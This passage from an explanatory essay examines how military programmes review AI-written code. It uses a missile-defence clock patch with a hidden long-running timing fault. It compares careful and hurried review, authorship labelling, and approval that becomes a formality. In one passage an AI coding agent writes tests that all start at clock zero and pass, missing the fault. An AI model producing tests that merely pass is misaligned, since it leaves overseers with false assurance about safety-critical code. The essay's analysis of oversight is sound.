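| 24 | 1/128 | 16 m |
| 72 | 1/64 | 31 m |
| 73 | 1/32 | 63 m |
| 100 | 1/32 | 63 m |

The gap doubles at 262,144 seconds, or about 72 hours and 49 minutes. A three-day endurance test would therefore end 49 minutes too early to show the radar losing a target.

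Two programmes could take this patch through the rules as follows. Both use an approved AI tool.

| Step | Careful programme | Hurried programme |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the change | Safety-critical, because people may die if the interceptor misses | Not safety-critical, because a miss is poor performance |
| Review the code | An engineer from another team asks how precisely the new format stores long running times | The engineer who requested the patch reads the changed lines and finds them correct |
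| Review the tests | A requirement covers 30 days of running, so testers set the clock forward | The agent's tests all start with the clock at zero, and all pass |
| Test under Directive 3000.09 | Engineers simulate interceptions after long runs | Engineers repeat the usual simulations and find no new operating state |
| Record the AI's role | The server logs the model, version and prompt with the change | The release documents list the model and version |
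| Release | The crew can return to the previous version | The crew can return to the previous version |

The careful programme should stop the patch at code review, because an engineer who knows the format can calculate the gap between storable times. If the reviewer misses the fault, the test with the clock set forward should reveal it. The instruction supports that test by requiring measurable, testable requirements for mission-critical functions, but somebody still has to think of including running time among them.

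The hurried programme can plausibly claim to have complied. The instruction requires reviewers to look for subtle bugs, and its reviewer looked and found none. If the programme had classified the patch as safety-critical, the patch would also have needed a person's approval, but the same engineer could have given it unless the programme's own rules required someone else. Returning to the previous version helps only if the crew notices the fault before missing an incoming missile.

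A counter-drone programme might face one fewer safety check. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on 28 September. The armed services may no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible when the system hasn't changed, because a second review would add little and drones can attack during the delay. But if the engineer described the clock patch as tidying, officials might not regard it as a material change, as happened when Boeing failed to flag the expansion of MCAS as significant.

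### Whether anyone can trace AI-written code

AI-written code has no reliable mark, so a reviewer usually can't tell if a programmer has copied ten lines from a chatbot and submitted them as their own. A ban on such code therefore depends on programmers obeying it, and a labelling rule depends on a person or tool adding the label. Even honest programmers may not know what to label, because the instruction doesn't specify whether an agent's routine still counts as AI-generated after an engineer rewrites half of it.

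A weapons programme can avoid much of this difficulty by recording authorship when the code is written. Giving each agent a separate account does this automatically. For tools that only suggest code, auditors can compare the tool's logs with what the programmer submitted. The Department of Defense play on code generation also suggests using software to warn about unlabelled AI code or block it before programmers submit it. A programmer could still retype lines from a chatbot on a phone, but putting non-public missile code into an unapproved chatbot would break the instruction's data rules.

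The programme could also review every safety-critical change to the same standard, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Programmers would then gain nothing by hiding their use of AI. The instruction permits this, because its human-approval rule is only a minimum. Uniform review is a better safeguard than a ban on AI-written code, since an engineer could have written the same faulty clock conversion by hand. A ban would also prevent programmes from using agents for small routines that come with a proof.

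A record of authorship is still useful after a failure. Suppose a release contains 2,000 changes, and 400 of them came from a model that turns out to handle clocks badly. The instruction clearly requires only a record that the programme used this model, so investigators would have to search all 2,000 changes. With a label on each change, they could start with the 400. They should then search the rest, because different models often make the same mistakes.

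Investigators would also want to know what the agent had been told to do. The Department of War play on agents mentions a draft numbered 8430.AA, which would have required records of "behavioral definitions", the standing instructions that control how an agent acts. Its number suggests it was an early version of Instruction 8430.01. The final text covers models, versions and datasets, but does not mention behavioral definitions.

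### When approval becomes a formality

The same play warns that human approval becomes "compliance theater" when reviewers cannot keep up with the AI's output. It recommends that teams monitor how much they review relative to that output. The instruction sets no limit on how many changes one person may approve. Elsewhere, reviewers have commented on a smaller share of changes as the volume grew.

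Accountability may give approvers a reason to be careful, as defenders of the rule can argue, but it does not give them more time. Someone who has to approve 40 changes in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If one of those changes later causes an accident, investigators will know whom to blame, even though the approver may not have had a realistic chance of finding the fault.

A programme can make approval more meaningful by requiring the approver to answer a specific question as well as sign. For the clock patch, the question could be how long the system can run before the calculated interval might be wrong by more than a thousandth of a second. The answer is about four and a half hours. An approver who had only skimmed the code would struggle to answer, and testers could check the figure by setting the clock forward. Someone other than the coding agent should choose the questions,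 because an agent that overlooked running time would probably not ask about it.

The programme should also limit how many safety-critical changes each person approves in a day, and let the rest wait. Approvers should start with the changes that crews need most. They could leave the clock patch until last, because the old code worked and the patch only made it tidier.
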